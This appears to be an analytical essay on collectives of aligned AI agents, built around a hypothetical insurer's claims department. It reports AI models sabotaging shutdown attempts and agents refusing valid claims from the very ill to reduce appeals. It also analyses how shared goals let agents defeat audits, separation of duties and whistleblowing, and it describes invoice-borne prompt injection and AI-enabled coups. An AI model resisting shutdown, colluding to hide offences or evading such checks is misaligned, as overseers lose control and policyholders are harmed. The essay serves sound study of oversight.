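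*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies the beta factor to groups of language-model agents. If all failures are shared, a redundant group cannot be more reliable than its most reliable member. Failures in the step that combines the agents' verdicts also limit reliability, because adding agents does not remove them.

But reviewers can also fail together without a shared flaw, because some cases are hard, as *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out in applying the beta factor to AI auditors. Suppose a tenth of bad payments are hard to spot, and each reviewer misses 55% of these and 5% of the rest. Each still misses 10% overall. Even if the reviewers have nothing in common, all five will miss about 5% of the hard payments (0.55⁵), which is about one in 200 of all bad payments.

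### How often language models err together

Instances of one model make largely the same mistakes. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed work to another, and scored the results by fixed rules. When both agents were instances of one model, both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one failed. If the two failed equally often, each shared about 95% of its failures with the other. Suppose five reviewers each miss 10% of bad payments, with a beta factor of 0.95, meaning that 95% of each reviewer's misses are common to all five. All five would then miss about 9.5% of bad payments, barely less than the 10% a single reviewer would miss.

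Part of this overlap may have come from the handoff, since an agent that receives bad work is more likely to fail. But the overlap fell significantly when Bhardwaj and colleagues replaced one of the agents with a different model. Using a model from a different company did not reduce it further.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, removed the effect of handoffs by collecting answers before the agents communicated. They asked 15 models for rough numerical estimates and got 2.5 million answers. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A standard formula shows how many independent answers would be as informative as *N* answers with an average error correlation of ρ:

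*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ).

Thirty copies are equivalent to 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906), or 1.1, independent copies. Averaging 30 copies' answers reduced the error by only 1.7% in the median case. Apart from a model's typical error on each question, the copies' errors were uncorrelated, but the typical errors made up about nine-tenths of the variation. Three rounds of debate reduced disagreement between copies by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged, so an assessor should not treat agreement after a debate as evidence that the answer is right.

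Using different models helps, but less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

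That study measured whether models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer, not how often they are wrong together. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often every model in a group is wrong at once. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 sentence pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The average model was wrong on about 325 pairs, and all the others were also wrong on roughly a sixth of those. The assumption that the five reviewers share a fifth of their misses is therefore not far-fetched.

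In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two responses to a prompt was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right more than 90% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The errors of a leading model and a smaller, freely available one had a correlation of only 0.07.

| Group | Average error correlation | Worth how many independent members |
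|---|---|---|
| 30 copies of one model (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| 30 different models, by the same formula (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Three leading models from different companies (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Ten judges built on five smaller models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Eleven leading and smaller models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |

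The last column describes how much information the group's average contains, not how likely all its members are to fail at once. In one set of calculations, *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* compared failure models for a system of 30 components, all with the same dependence between pairs. The average number of components hit by the first failure ranged from 2 to 15, depending on the model. An assessor should therefore count how often the whole group fails together, as Kohli did. She should also let the agents communicate first, because *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) found that errors were often more correlated when agents debated or worked in a chain than when they answered separately.

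More independence does not always produce better decisions. A majority vote of the eleven mixed models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a larger loss from voting. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

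The results also vary a lot between tasks. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) found weak or negative correlations between different companies' models on three of four tasks, and correlations of 0.38 to 0.50 on the fourth. None of these studies covers insurance claims, so the insurer would have to measure the correlation between its own reviewers.

### When the shared goal is wrong

These figures all concern errors of judgement, where a reviewer would have stopped the payment if it had understood the case. If the shared goal is wrong, every reviewer can understand the case and still approve a bad decision.

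Suppose the insurer wanted claims settled correctly but trained its agents to minimise successful appeals. The agents could serve this goal by refusing valid claims from people unlikely to appeal, such as the very ill. Handlers would refuse these claims, and auditors would object only to refusals that might lead to an appeal. The beta factor for this kind of error is 1, so twelve auditors would catch no more of these errors than one, even if they never misread a file and ran on twelve different models.

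When a human firm has a harmful policy, its employees rarely all want what the policy is meant to achieve. Some work slowly, refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. If each of 100 employees has a 1% chance of reporting the policy to a regulator, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 63%. Real colleagues influence one another, so the chance may be lower. In a collective of AI agents that all share the harmful goal, it would be practically zero. Even in the Hugging Face attack, where the agents' interests largely overlapped, one agent refused to take part.

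The same unanimity protects policyholders if the goal is good. A corrupt executive who wanted to cheat them could not find a handler willing to do it, because agents that all wanted correct settlements would all refuse. An assessor can therefore worry less about the worst few members than she would with a human department, and should spend more of her time on the goal, since a mistake there affects every agent.

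### The safety record of human firms

Large firms coordinate thousands of people, mostly without disaster, but an AI collective with the same roles, rules and audits may be less safe. Agents can spread an error faster than people can intervene, one flaw can affect every copy, and dismissal does not deter them. Reid and colleagues still accept part of the analogy with firms. Organisations have long limited each employee's permissions, prevented the same person from requesting and approving a payment, and kept audit trails, and they can extend these practices to AI agents.

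A perfectly aligned collective has no self-interested misconduct to deter, so the last difference matters less. The greater difficulty is that a firm's record comes from both its rules and its people, and alignment removes some of what the people contributed.

Suppose that over ten years, an insurer's employees attempt 100 frauds for their own benefit, and its executives give 20 orders that would seriously harm customers. Audits stop 95 of the frauds, and employees who object, delay or leak stop 16 of the orders, so 5 frauds and 4 harmful orders succeed. If the insurer replaces its employees with agents that all want what the executives want, the frauds stop but all 20 orders are carried out. The number of harmful events rises from 9 to 20, even though the audits are as good as before.

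If the employees had stopped only 4 of the 20 orders, the same change would have reduced the total from 21 to 20. The numbers are invented, but they show why a good record is not enough to predict the effect of replacing people with aligned agents. The assessor would also need to know how past problems came to light. The record is encouraging if audits found most of them, but if most came to light because an employee objected, it is weak evidence about a collective in which nobody would object.

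Firms may also benefit from the variety of their employees' mistakes. Kohli estimates that panels of people were about twice as independent as the panel of language models. But Kohli counted an answer as correct if most of 100 people had given it, and simulated the human panels by drawing from the same people's answers. A misunderstanding most of them shared would have counted as correct, which probably favours the human panels.

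Forecasting provides a better comparison because forecasts can be checked against what happened. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for people. The human figures come from an earlier study, so some of the difference may be due to differences in the questions.

The record also covers only groups of limited size. An AI collective could become far larger than any firm, and no firm has tested its rules at that scale. By a rough extrapolation from Genewein and colleagues, another decade of growth at recent rates could let developers run ten billion instances for every one they can run today.

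### What becomes easier to assess

Perfect alignment also simplifies the assessor's work, because she has only one goal to examine. In a department of 100 people, she has to consider what each person might want and how they might bargain, bluff or form alliances.

If the agents also share weights, testing one copy provides evidence about the others. Their errors overlap, which makes extra reviewers nearly useless but can help when every step of a task has to succeed. Suppose a claim passes through five agents, each of which handles 90% of claims correctly. All five steps are right for 59% of claims if the agents fail independently, and for 90% if they all fail on the same claims.

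Shared weights also make some errors easier to correct. An insurer that discovers a misunderstanding among its 80 human handlers has to retrain 80 people, some of whom will forget what they learned. A single update reaches all 80 instances of a model, though so would any mistake the update might contain.

Some errors have no simple correction. Fortuna and Bertalanič adjusted their models' estimates with a formula based on questions with known answers. This removed each model's overall tendency to guess too high or too low, but not its errors on individual questions. Updating the weights also doesn't correct what agents have written down. The agents in the AI Village kept returning to the empty file because it was still in their shared storage.

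### Shared goals without shared weights

Many of these risks and advantages come from shared weights and not from alignment, and a collective can have either without the other.

| | Same weights | Different weights |
|---|---|---|
| Shared goal | No conflict, but mostly the same mistakes | No conflict, and perhaps fewer shared mistakes |
| Conflicting goals | Conflict, and mostly the same mistakes | Conflict, but perhaps fewer shared mistakes |

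The assessor should ask what all the agents would want that they shouldn't, and what they would all fail to notice. Building the agents on different models can help only with the second question.

*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested how well language models understood what players knew in Hanabi, a card game in which all players win or lose together. Four different Claude models were individually less accurate than copies of the best one, Opus 5.5, but they were less often wrong at the same time about a player who had received a hint (7.5% of cases, compared with 9.0% for the copies). The difference is modest, which fits the paper's finding that mixing models removes errors peculiar to one model but not those due to difficult cases.

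Giving agents different personas does less to make their errors independent than using different models. In *Social Chain of Thought* (2026), giving instances of one model different personas reduced the correlation of their errors only from 0.69 to 0.65. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that even coming from different companies is a poor guide to whether models fail independently, and recommends measuring how the models behave.

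Different models can also fail together because they rely on the same evidence. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulated three reviewers, with approval from any two needed for an action. When all three received the same faulty evidence, they approved unsafe actions in 97.3% of cases if they had the same model label and in 96.8% if they had different ones. With separate routes to the evidence, the rate fell to 6.7%. These rates depend on how the simulation was programmed, but the mechanism is plausible, since five different models may all accept a policyholder's invoice if it is forged well enough.

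An insurer that uses several models gives up some of the advantages of copies. It has to correct each model separately and check separately that each has the intended goal. If one has a slightly different goal, the department is no longer perfectly aligned, which can lead to worse outcomes, as Sourbut and colleagues showed in their games.

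## Who is accountable for what the collective does

Tests will not catch every failure, so policyholders will sometimes lose money. Suppose the insurer's 100 AI agents underpay 2,000 claims for water damage by an average of $300, or $600,000 in total. One group of agents lists the damaged belongings and reduces their value for wear. A second group sets the payments and, not knowing this, reduces the value for wear again. A policyholder whose $1,600 carpet had lost a quarter of its value should get $1,200 but gets $900. Every agent follows its instructions and wants claims settled correctly.

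The insurer owes the policyholders the missing money in any case, because it promised in their policies to pay them. It is harder to decide whether anyone deserves blame or punishment, and the answer may depend on whether the department is one agent or a hundred.

### Who answers for a human department

If 100 employees had made this mistake, a court would look first at their employer. Employers are generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if they chose and supervised those employees carefully. Employers are usually not liable for what employees do purely for their own ends. In 1995, for example, a California court refused on this basis to hold a hospital liable for a sexual assault by a staff member. An employer can still be liable for its own carelessness in hiring or supervision.

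Employees also remain personally liable for wrongs they commit at work. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) explains why a legal system needs both kinds of liability, using the example of a Walmart employee who murders several people. Walmart could perhaps have prevented the murders by choosing its staff better, but it often cannot know what an employee is planning. The employee does know, and can decide not to go through with it.

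A further difficulty in large firms is that the facts that make an act wrong may be spread among several people. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash on 31 occasions by presenting several cheques at once, each for less than that amount. The bank had to report cash withdrawals above $10,000 but had not reported these. The trial judge told the jury to add together what the different employees knew and treat the total as the bank's knowledge. The jury convicted the bank, and the appeal court approved the instruction. It reasoned that companies divide their knowledge into small parts, so what a company knows is the sum of those parts.

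In effect, this rule judges a company as if it were the single, fully informed agent of team theory. If a court applied it to the underpaid claims, the insurer would be treated as knowing about both deductions, although no single handler knows about both. But knowing the facts is different from intending the result, and the appeal court also looked for evidence that the bank had broken the law wilfully. It found that evidence in the bank's flagrant indifference to its duties. Later courts have been reluctant to combine employees' innocent intentions into a guilty one.

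Sometimes many people contribute to a harm but none of them does enough to deserve much blame. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands". In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) gives the example of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but the courts never held anyone responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List calls such a shortfall a responsibility gap. He thinks holding the company itself responsible might have closed it.

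Current law holds only people, companies and similar bodies liable. Arbel and colleagues point out in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* that an AI agent cannot own property, make contracts or be sued. Replacing the insurer's 100 employees with AI agents therefore removes 100 people whom a court could have held personally liable. The insurer, its managers, and the companies that developed the model and assembled the agents could still be held liable. The problem of many hands may reappear among these companies, since each may have done its own part with reasonable care.

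### When two companies count as one

Antitrust lawyers have had to answer a similar question about companies. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement needs at least two parties, so courts have to decide when two companies count as one.

In *Copperweld* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a parent company can conspire with its wholly owned subsidiary. Copperweld had bought Regal, a steel tubing manufacturer, and made it a wholly owned subsidiary. When Regal's former president set up a competing firm, Copperweld sent a warning letter to a supplier, which then cancelled the new firm's order for machinery. The firm opened nine months late and sued. A jury found that Copperweld and Regal had conspired against it and awarded about $2.5 million, which antitrust law tripled.

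The Supreme Court overturned this verdict by five votes to three. It explained that agreements between competitors are dangerous because they remove "independent centers of decisionmaking" from the market. An agreement between a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary removes no such center, because the two already have "a complete unity of interest". The Court compared them to a team of horses with a single driver. The jury had considered whether the companies had separate managers, offices, records and bank accounts, but the Court thought these were matters of form rather than substance.

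In *American Needle* (2010), the Court considered whether the same reasoning protected the 32 teams of the National Football League. The teams licensed their trademarks through a jointly owned company, which had given Reebok the exclusive right to make caps with their logos. They argued that they acted as one through this company, but the Court unanimously disagreed. It asked whether the arrangement joined independent centres of decision-making, and found that it did, because the teams had separate owners and competed for fans, players and trademark income. Their shared interest in promoting the league did not make them a single actor.

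The insurer's 100 AI agents are one actor under *Copperweld* because they have a single goal, and their separate files matter no more than Regal's separate records did. They are also one actor under *American Needle*, since they were never independent competitors. But 100 human employees would also count as one actor. The Court said in *Copperweld* that a firm's officers and employees are not separate economic actors, and it made no exception for firms whose staff compete for promotion. The test therefore cannot show what perfect alignment changes.

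Under the test, there can even be two actors where a philosopher might see one agent. Suppose two rival insurers agreed to let one perfectly aligned collective set premiums for both. The collective would have a single goal, but the agreement would join two companies that used to set their premiums independently. A court would probably treat the arrangement as an agreement between competitors, because it would ask whether the insurers, not the AI agents, were independent.

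These cases are about competition. The *Copperweld* jury counted the companies separately when it considered other wrongs. It found that only Copperweld had interfered with the supplier's contract, and that only Regal had slandered the new firm to a customer, for which it owed $15,000. Courts can sensibly treat the same two companies as one for some purposes and not for others.

### Why AI agents are hard to count

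Arbel and colleagues want a way to count AI agents that would help courts deal with them directly. In their opening example, set in 2030, someone lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself and consults AI agents from several other companies. Three months later, FBI agents arrive and say that the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody can identify which one approved the use of that connection.

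Arbel and colleagues distinguish two identity problems. The "thin" problem is connecting each AI action to a person who may have to answer for it, much as banks must identify their customers. The "thick" problem is dividing AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a sanction reaches the AI that caused the harm. They argue that thin identity is not enough, because an AI's owner may be abroad or have no money, and even a careful owner cannot check every decision an agent makes.

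They don't claim that AI agents feel fear or deserve punishment. Their argument is that agents adapt to obstacles and costs in pursuing their goals, so a sanction that makes a harmful act costly will steer a competent agent away from it. But the sanction has to affect the right agent. Arbel and colleagues describe six difficulties in identifying it:

- An AI can start many copies of itself for one job, and it is unclear whether each is a separate agent.
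- AIs built on different companies' models can work together as closely as copies do.
- A developer can replace an agent's weights, instructions and memories until nothing of the original remains.
- Some agents exist for only seconds, while others may last for years.
- A copy may include just the weights, or also the instructions and memories, and it may be unclear which of two copies continues the original.
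- Researchers cannot yet read an AI's goals reliably from its weights, and two agents may behave alike while pursuing different goals.

Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, to show why it matters how many agents we count. Anna gets the blame for whatever either twin does wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so a court has to tell them apart. But suppose each twin is happy as long as either of them gets what she wants. Anna would then gladly confess to Betty's crimes, or give Betty all her property before a court could seize it. In that case, Arbel and colleagues would treat the twins as one agent and punish both.

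A perfectly aligned agent that wanted only to advance the shared goal would take the blame for another whenever this helped. Courts that wanted to influence such agents should therefore sanction all of them together, even if the agents know different things.

But a shared goal does not ensure that the sanction will work. If a regulator fined the department for underpaying claims, each group of handlers might check its own deduction, find it correct and change nothing. Anna and Betty can respond to a punishment because each understands what they did wrong, but the handlers would first have to compare their files to find out.

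### A company that AIs would run

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", to solve both identity problems. Humans would own it, AIs would run it, and a public register would list its owners. It could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued.

An AI manager would hold a cryptographic key, and no action would legally count as the company's without it. The manager could give other AIs limited permissions. A claims handler, for example, might be allowed to make payments of up to $5,000, while an auditor could read files but not pay anyone. Every action would leave a record of the permission that authorised it. Investigators could trace a payment to the company and its owners without first deciding how many agents had taken part.

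To secure thick identity, Arbel and colleagues rely on AIs' need for money and computing power, which are useful for almost any goal. The manager would lose these resources if it gave control to an AI with different goals, so it would give broad powers only to AIs that shared its own. It could safely trust a copy that shared its goal, but a copy with a self-referring goal would compete with the original for resources. Managers would sometimes choose badly, but an A-corp whose members worked against one another would waste its assets and fail, so the surviving A-corps would tend to be coherent agents.

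No A-corp exists yet, so nobody has tested this prediction. Human firms often survive for decades with unresolved conflicts of interest, which suggests that competition might take a long time to eliminate incoherent A-corps.

A bigger difficulty for a perfectly aligned collective is that the argument explains why agents with different goals would not share an A-corp, but not why agents with the same goal would stay in one. The 100 handlers could divide themselves among ten A-corps and leave the riskiest work to one that owned very little. If a court took everything that A-corp had, the other nine would keep pursuing the same goal.

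Human owners already do something similar. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 New York case, an injured pedestrian claimed that a taxi business had divided its cabs among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The court held that the complaint, as it stood, was not enough to make the owner pay. Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding each A-corp to discourage such splitting, and they want courts to be quick to disregard the corporate form when owners abuse it. But a court would then have to decide which A-corps belonged together, so it would still have to count agents.

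A-corps could also leave victims with less money. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners normally lose no more than they have invested. If the claims department owed policyholders $600,000 but were an A-corp with assets of $200,000, they might never recover the other $400,000. An insurer that runs the department itself owes the full amount. Arbel and colleagues argue that limited liability would encourage owners to register their AIs, but are open to stricter rules if it works badly. An A-corp therefore seems more useful for agents that nobody can trace than for a department that clearly belongs to an insurer.

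On 29 May 2026, Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill to create "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that corporate personhood would give AI broad access to financial, economic and political systems. Arbel and colleagues reply on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that AI agents will enter these systems anyway, and that registration would let the law reach their assets. They criticise the Argentine bill for making automated companies liable for harm their agents cause without providing the registers and digital keys that victims would need to find the right company.

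### Whether an AI could be responsible

Arbel and colleagues want to influence AI agents, which does not require blaming them. List argues that AI systems could in principle also be morally responsible, as he thinks some corporations already are. He gives three conditions:

- Moral agency: it can judge whether its options are right or wrong and respond appropriately to those judgements.
- Knowledge: it has the information it needs to make these judgements, or reasonable access to it.
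- Control: it has the control required to choose between its options.

A responsibility gap is not enough to make something responsible. A hurricane is not to blame for the damage it does, even if nobody else is. Corporations can meet the conditions for responsibility, in List's view, because they can have procedures, such as ethics committees, for making moral judgements and acting on them. People can give a corporation reasons to change its conduct and ask it to justify what it has done. List thought in 2021 that AI systems did not yet meet the conditions, but he saw no reason in principle why they couldn't in future.

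A collective may fail the first condition even if some of its members meet it, as when agents in Shen and colleagues' AI consultancy ignored others that raised ethical concerns. The insurer's department might do better on the second condition. No handler knew about both deductions, but the department had reasonable access to this information because it could have compared its files.

List proposes that regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system itself is fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives take on full responsibility. He suggests strict liability as a fallback, under which owners or operators would pay for any harm the system caused, even if they had done nothing wrong.

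*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published reply, argues that these conditions are too demanding. Nobody may be able to build a moral AI, and waiting for one could deprive people of great benefits. Doctors often misdiagnose patients, so an AI that made fewer mistakes could save lives without being a moral agent. Regulators could withdraw it if it proved dangerous. The reply also objects to strict liability. Responsibility gaps arise because no person is fully responsible, so it would be unfair to make someone bear the full cost to close the gap. No-fault insurance could compensate injured patients without blaming anyone.

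This objection is stronger for medicine than for the claims department. The insurer chose to use the agents, profits from them and can spread the cost of their mistakes over all its customers, so it seems fair to make it pay. The reply comes close to accepting this when it says the most plausible form of strict liability would simply hold companies responsible for what they produce. A no-fault scheme would also give insurers less reason to prevent mistakes, unless those with worse records had to pay more into it.

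Courts may not need to settle whether an AI can be moral before they hold a company liable for its AI as they would for an employee. A referee suggested to List that a court could ask only whether the AI had acted unreasonably, by an objective standard, while serving the company's purposes. Under this test, if an insurer's AI deducted wear twice and a careful human handler would not have, the insurer would be liable as if an employee had done it.

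### The underpaid claims, with one agent or a hundred

The insurer owes $600,000 whether the department is one agent or a hundred, but the distinction could affect where an investigator looks for fault and which sanctions a regulator uses.

| | The department is one agent | The department is 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| What it knew | It had both deductions in its files | No handler knew about both |
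| Who was at fault for the double deduction | The department, for failing to compare its own records | Perhaps no handler, but possibly whoever divided up the work |
| Who intended the underpayment, if the goal was to pay less | The department | Every handler that knowingly took part |
| Whom a sanction on the AI reaches | The whole department, for example through retraining | The instances that handled the claims |
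| Whether it deters | It can, if the department loses something it wants and can respond as a whole | Hardly, if other copies pursue the same goal |

On the second reading, the investigation turns to people. List holds that people share responsibility for an AI's actions only if they acted through the system, authorised its actions or designed it. No person settled the 2,000 claims, but somebody decided that two groups would handle the same belongings and didn't specify which should deduct for wear. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen the problem, some of the responsibility may belong to no one, even though the policyholders get their money.

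Now suppose the agents underpaid deliberately, because their shared goal was to save the insurer money. If a regulator deleted one guilty handler, it would not mind, since it had no goals about itself, and the insurer could start a new copy within minutes. Even if this cost $100 in computing time, the collective would still have saved almost $600,000.

A financial penalty on the insurer would work better. If regulators discovered one such scheme in four, the insurer would need to lose more than $2.4 million each time to make underpayment unprofitable on average. It would repay $600,000 to the policyholders and pay a fine of more than $1.8 million. Agents that wanted to save the insurer money would take the penalty into account whether they were one agent or many. Agents with the narrower goal of keeping claim payments low might ignore the fine, because a fine is not a claim payment. The insurer's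 managers would then have to change the agents' goal.

Deletion might deter agents that wanted to keep running, but only if they expected regulators to find the right copy. If regulators could not tell 100 identical handlers apart and deleted one at random, the offender would face a 1% chance of deletion. If they deleted all 100, every handler would have a reason to stop the others from breaking the rules, but also to help hide an offence that had already happened.

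Whether the threat of deletion deters an AI may also depend on what it counts as its own survival. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments in which some AI models sabotaged attempts to shut them down. These models resisted more often when they were told in their instructions that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. The effect was fairly small, but it suggests that deleting one copy may deter an AI less when it knows that others remain.

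In the original example, the agents want claims settled correctly, so they need no threat to correct the double deduction. The regulator only has to explain the mistake and make sure both groups of handlers learn of it. A fine could still be useful because it would give the insurer's managers a reason to look for the next such mistake before policyholders lose money.

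## What happens to checks and balances

A fine comes after policyholders have lost money, but the insurer's human department also has checks that can stop a bad payment or order earlier. Nobody may both approve a claim and pay it, auditors re-examine a sample of decisions, and employees can report wrongdoing, refuse an order or resign. These checks catch honest mistakes and restrain people who would abuse their position.

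Auditors treat fraud and error as different problems. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its fraud standard, *AS 2401*, distinguishes the two by intent and warns that a procedure that is good at finding errors may be bad at finding fraud. An auditor who compares payments with invoices will notice if a handler forgot to file an invoice, but may be fooled by a thief who forged one.

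### Why rival interests prevent abuse

The classic argument for checks against abuse is in James Madison's *The Federalist 51*, a 1788 essay defending the proposed US Constitution. The Constitution divided power between a legislature, an executive and courts, but Madison doubted that this division would last unless somebody wanted to defend it. He wanted each branch to have "a will of its own". Its members should depend as little as possible on the other branches for their appointment and pay, and they should have the legal means and a personal motive to resist when another branch tries to take their powers. A president who enjoys power will veto a bill that reduces it, whether or not he cares about the Constitution. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," Madison wrote, and he saw the same principle at work in private life.

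Checks and balances depend on rival interests, which perfect alignment removes. No member of the claims department would cheat the others, since none wants anything for itself. But if their shared goal is bad, the department as a whole can still cheat policyholders, and no member has a motive to stop it.

Perfectly aligned agents can still check each other for errors. An auditor can find a handler's mistake while wanting exactly what the handler wants, if it has different evidence or reasons differently. Shared weights weaken this check because they make the agents more likely to fail for the same reason.

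### The claims department's five checks

| Check | What it needs | Against abuse that serves the shared goal | Against error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of duties | Members who will not collude | Fails | Works if the second agent has other evidence |
| Internal audit | Auditors who do not want what the handlers want, or who know something else | Fails | Works if the auditor errs independently |
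| Whistleblowing | A member who objects, and somebody to tell | Fails | Survives as ordinary reporting |
| Refusal | A member who judges an order differently | Fails | Works if the member knows something the manager does not |
| Resignation | A reason to leave | Disappears | Disappears |

Separation of duties means dividing a transaction among several people. The University of Northern Iowa's *Segregation of Duties (SOD)* lists three duties that an organisation should keep apart: holding assets, authorising transactions and recording them. No employee or group of employees should be able both to commit a fraud and to conceal it. In the claims department, one agent might approve a payment, another transfer the money and a third record it, but if the agents are perfectly aligned, they are a group that can do all three.

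Accountants know that collusion can defeat this check. The US Government Accountability Office's *Federal Internal Control Standards* explains that separating duties makes it harder for managers to override controls but "cannot absolutely prevent it", because two or more employees may act together. Human colluders have to find each other, agree how to split the money, and trust each other to keep quiet. Anyone they approach might report them. Perfectly aligned agents that all favour an improper payment don't have these difficulties.

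Suppose 5% of the insurer's employees would steal if they got the chance. If a theft takes two employees and the insurer pairs them at random, both are willing in only 0.25% of cases. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the AI agents' shared goal favours improper payments. Because every agent has the same goal, requiring two or even ten of them to approve a payment leaves the risk at 5%.

Separating duties still protects the insurer if an outsider gains control of one agent. A policyholder might hide instructions in an invoice that make a handler approve a payment of $50,000. That handler is no longer aligned with the others, but it cannot transfer the money itself. The agent that makes transfers should check the payment against the policy rather than the invoice, or the hidden instructions might work on it too.

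Collusion also makes audits less reliable. The PCAOB warns that several people may give an auditor the same misleading explanation, so that false evidence looks persuasive. Auditors that shared a bad goal with the handlers would help write that explanation. But if the goal is good, auditing is easier than in a human department, because handlers have no reason to hide their mistakes and can tell the auditors which decisions they were least sure about. The auditors should still examine some claims at random, since handlers can be wrong about decisions they were sure of.

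Whistleblowers need a way to report their own managers, and the GAO standards describe separate reporting lines for this, such as confidential hotlines. Aligned agents don't need confidentiality, because nobody would retaliate against them. A handler might still need a separate reporting line if an outsider had gained control of its manager. But if the shared goal is bad, no agent will use the hotline, and the insurer may take the lack of reports as a sign that nothing is wrong.

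A handler that shares its manager's goal can still have good reason to refuse an order. Suppose the manager orders immediate payment of every claim from a flooded street, and one handler has a report that a house there burned down the week before the flood. It should hold payment of the claim for that house until the manager has seen the report. But it would not refuse an order just because the order was illegal, unless breaking the law made correct settlements less likely.

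Nobody resigns from a perfectly aligned collective in protest, so the insurer also loses the warning that Hirschman thought departures give.

### Leaders who no longer need people

In a government, the same checks restrain leaders who want more power than the law gives them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove one of the oldest checks, a leader's need for other people's cooperation. To seize a country, a leader needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the ministries, and many other people to keep working. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. If the leader could replace them with AI systems loyal only to him, their refusal would no longer stop him.

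The argument does not require the AI systems to seek power for themselves. One reader of the report on the forum LessWrong commented "Seems like alignment is working" about a case in which AIs take over a country on someone's instructions and then hand him the power.

Replacing people with AI agents can weaken a check on power even if each agent is as likely as a person to refuse an order, because the agents may all make the same decision. Suppose a leader needs all ten of a capital's army units to arrest the legislature, and each commander has a 90% chance of obeying. If the commanders decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the commanders are instances of one model that always decide alike, the chance is 90%.

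But by the same calculation, a leader who needs only one unit and can choose any willing commander will almost certainly find one among ten people. The ten instances would all refuse 10% of the time, leaving him nobody else to ask. Copies are a weaker check than people when a leader needs nearly everyone, but a stronger one when he can work around those who refuse, as the agents in Shen and colleagues' AI consultancy did. Human commanders also watch one another before they decide, so neither calculation describes a real coup very well.

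Another objection is that people are not a reliable check. Soldiers have carried out many coups and massacres, and an AI whose developer built it to refuse such orders might refuse more consistently. This is a good reason to build such an AI, but it is less reassuring if the leader chooses the army's AI, since he could choose one that is loyal to him.

The LessWrong reader also argued that the leader would have to trust the AI systems to hand over the power they had seized, and could not easily use people to control them at the same time. This might deter a cautious leader, because it is hard to prove that an AI is loyal. But the reader concluded that an attempt would make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power for itself, which would also be dangerous for everyone else. A leader whose AI systems were perfectly aligned with him would not have this problem.

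The most important objection seems to be that courts, legislatures, companies and other countries would have AI systems too, and could react while the leader was still replacing the army and civil service. How well they could respond depends on how widely available the most capable systems are. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe exclusive access to such systems as one of the dangers.

### Agents that refuse illegal orders

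*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to obey the law. Such agents would refuse to do anything illegal for their principals, the people or organisations they work for. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that governments should verify that AI agents obey the law before entrusting them with government power.

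Since the law imposes duties only on persons, an AI agent strictly speaking cannot break it. Courts could get around this by asking whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, prefers to give AI agents real legal duties, though not necessarily rights. He points out that AI agents may soon do things a judge would struggle to imagine a human doing, such as delegating work to copies of themselves whose thoughts they can predict almost perfectly. Real duties would also make it easier for courts to develop rules for when several instances of a model count as one actor.

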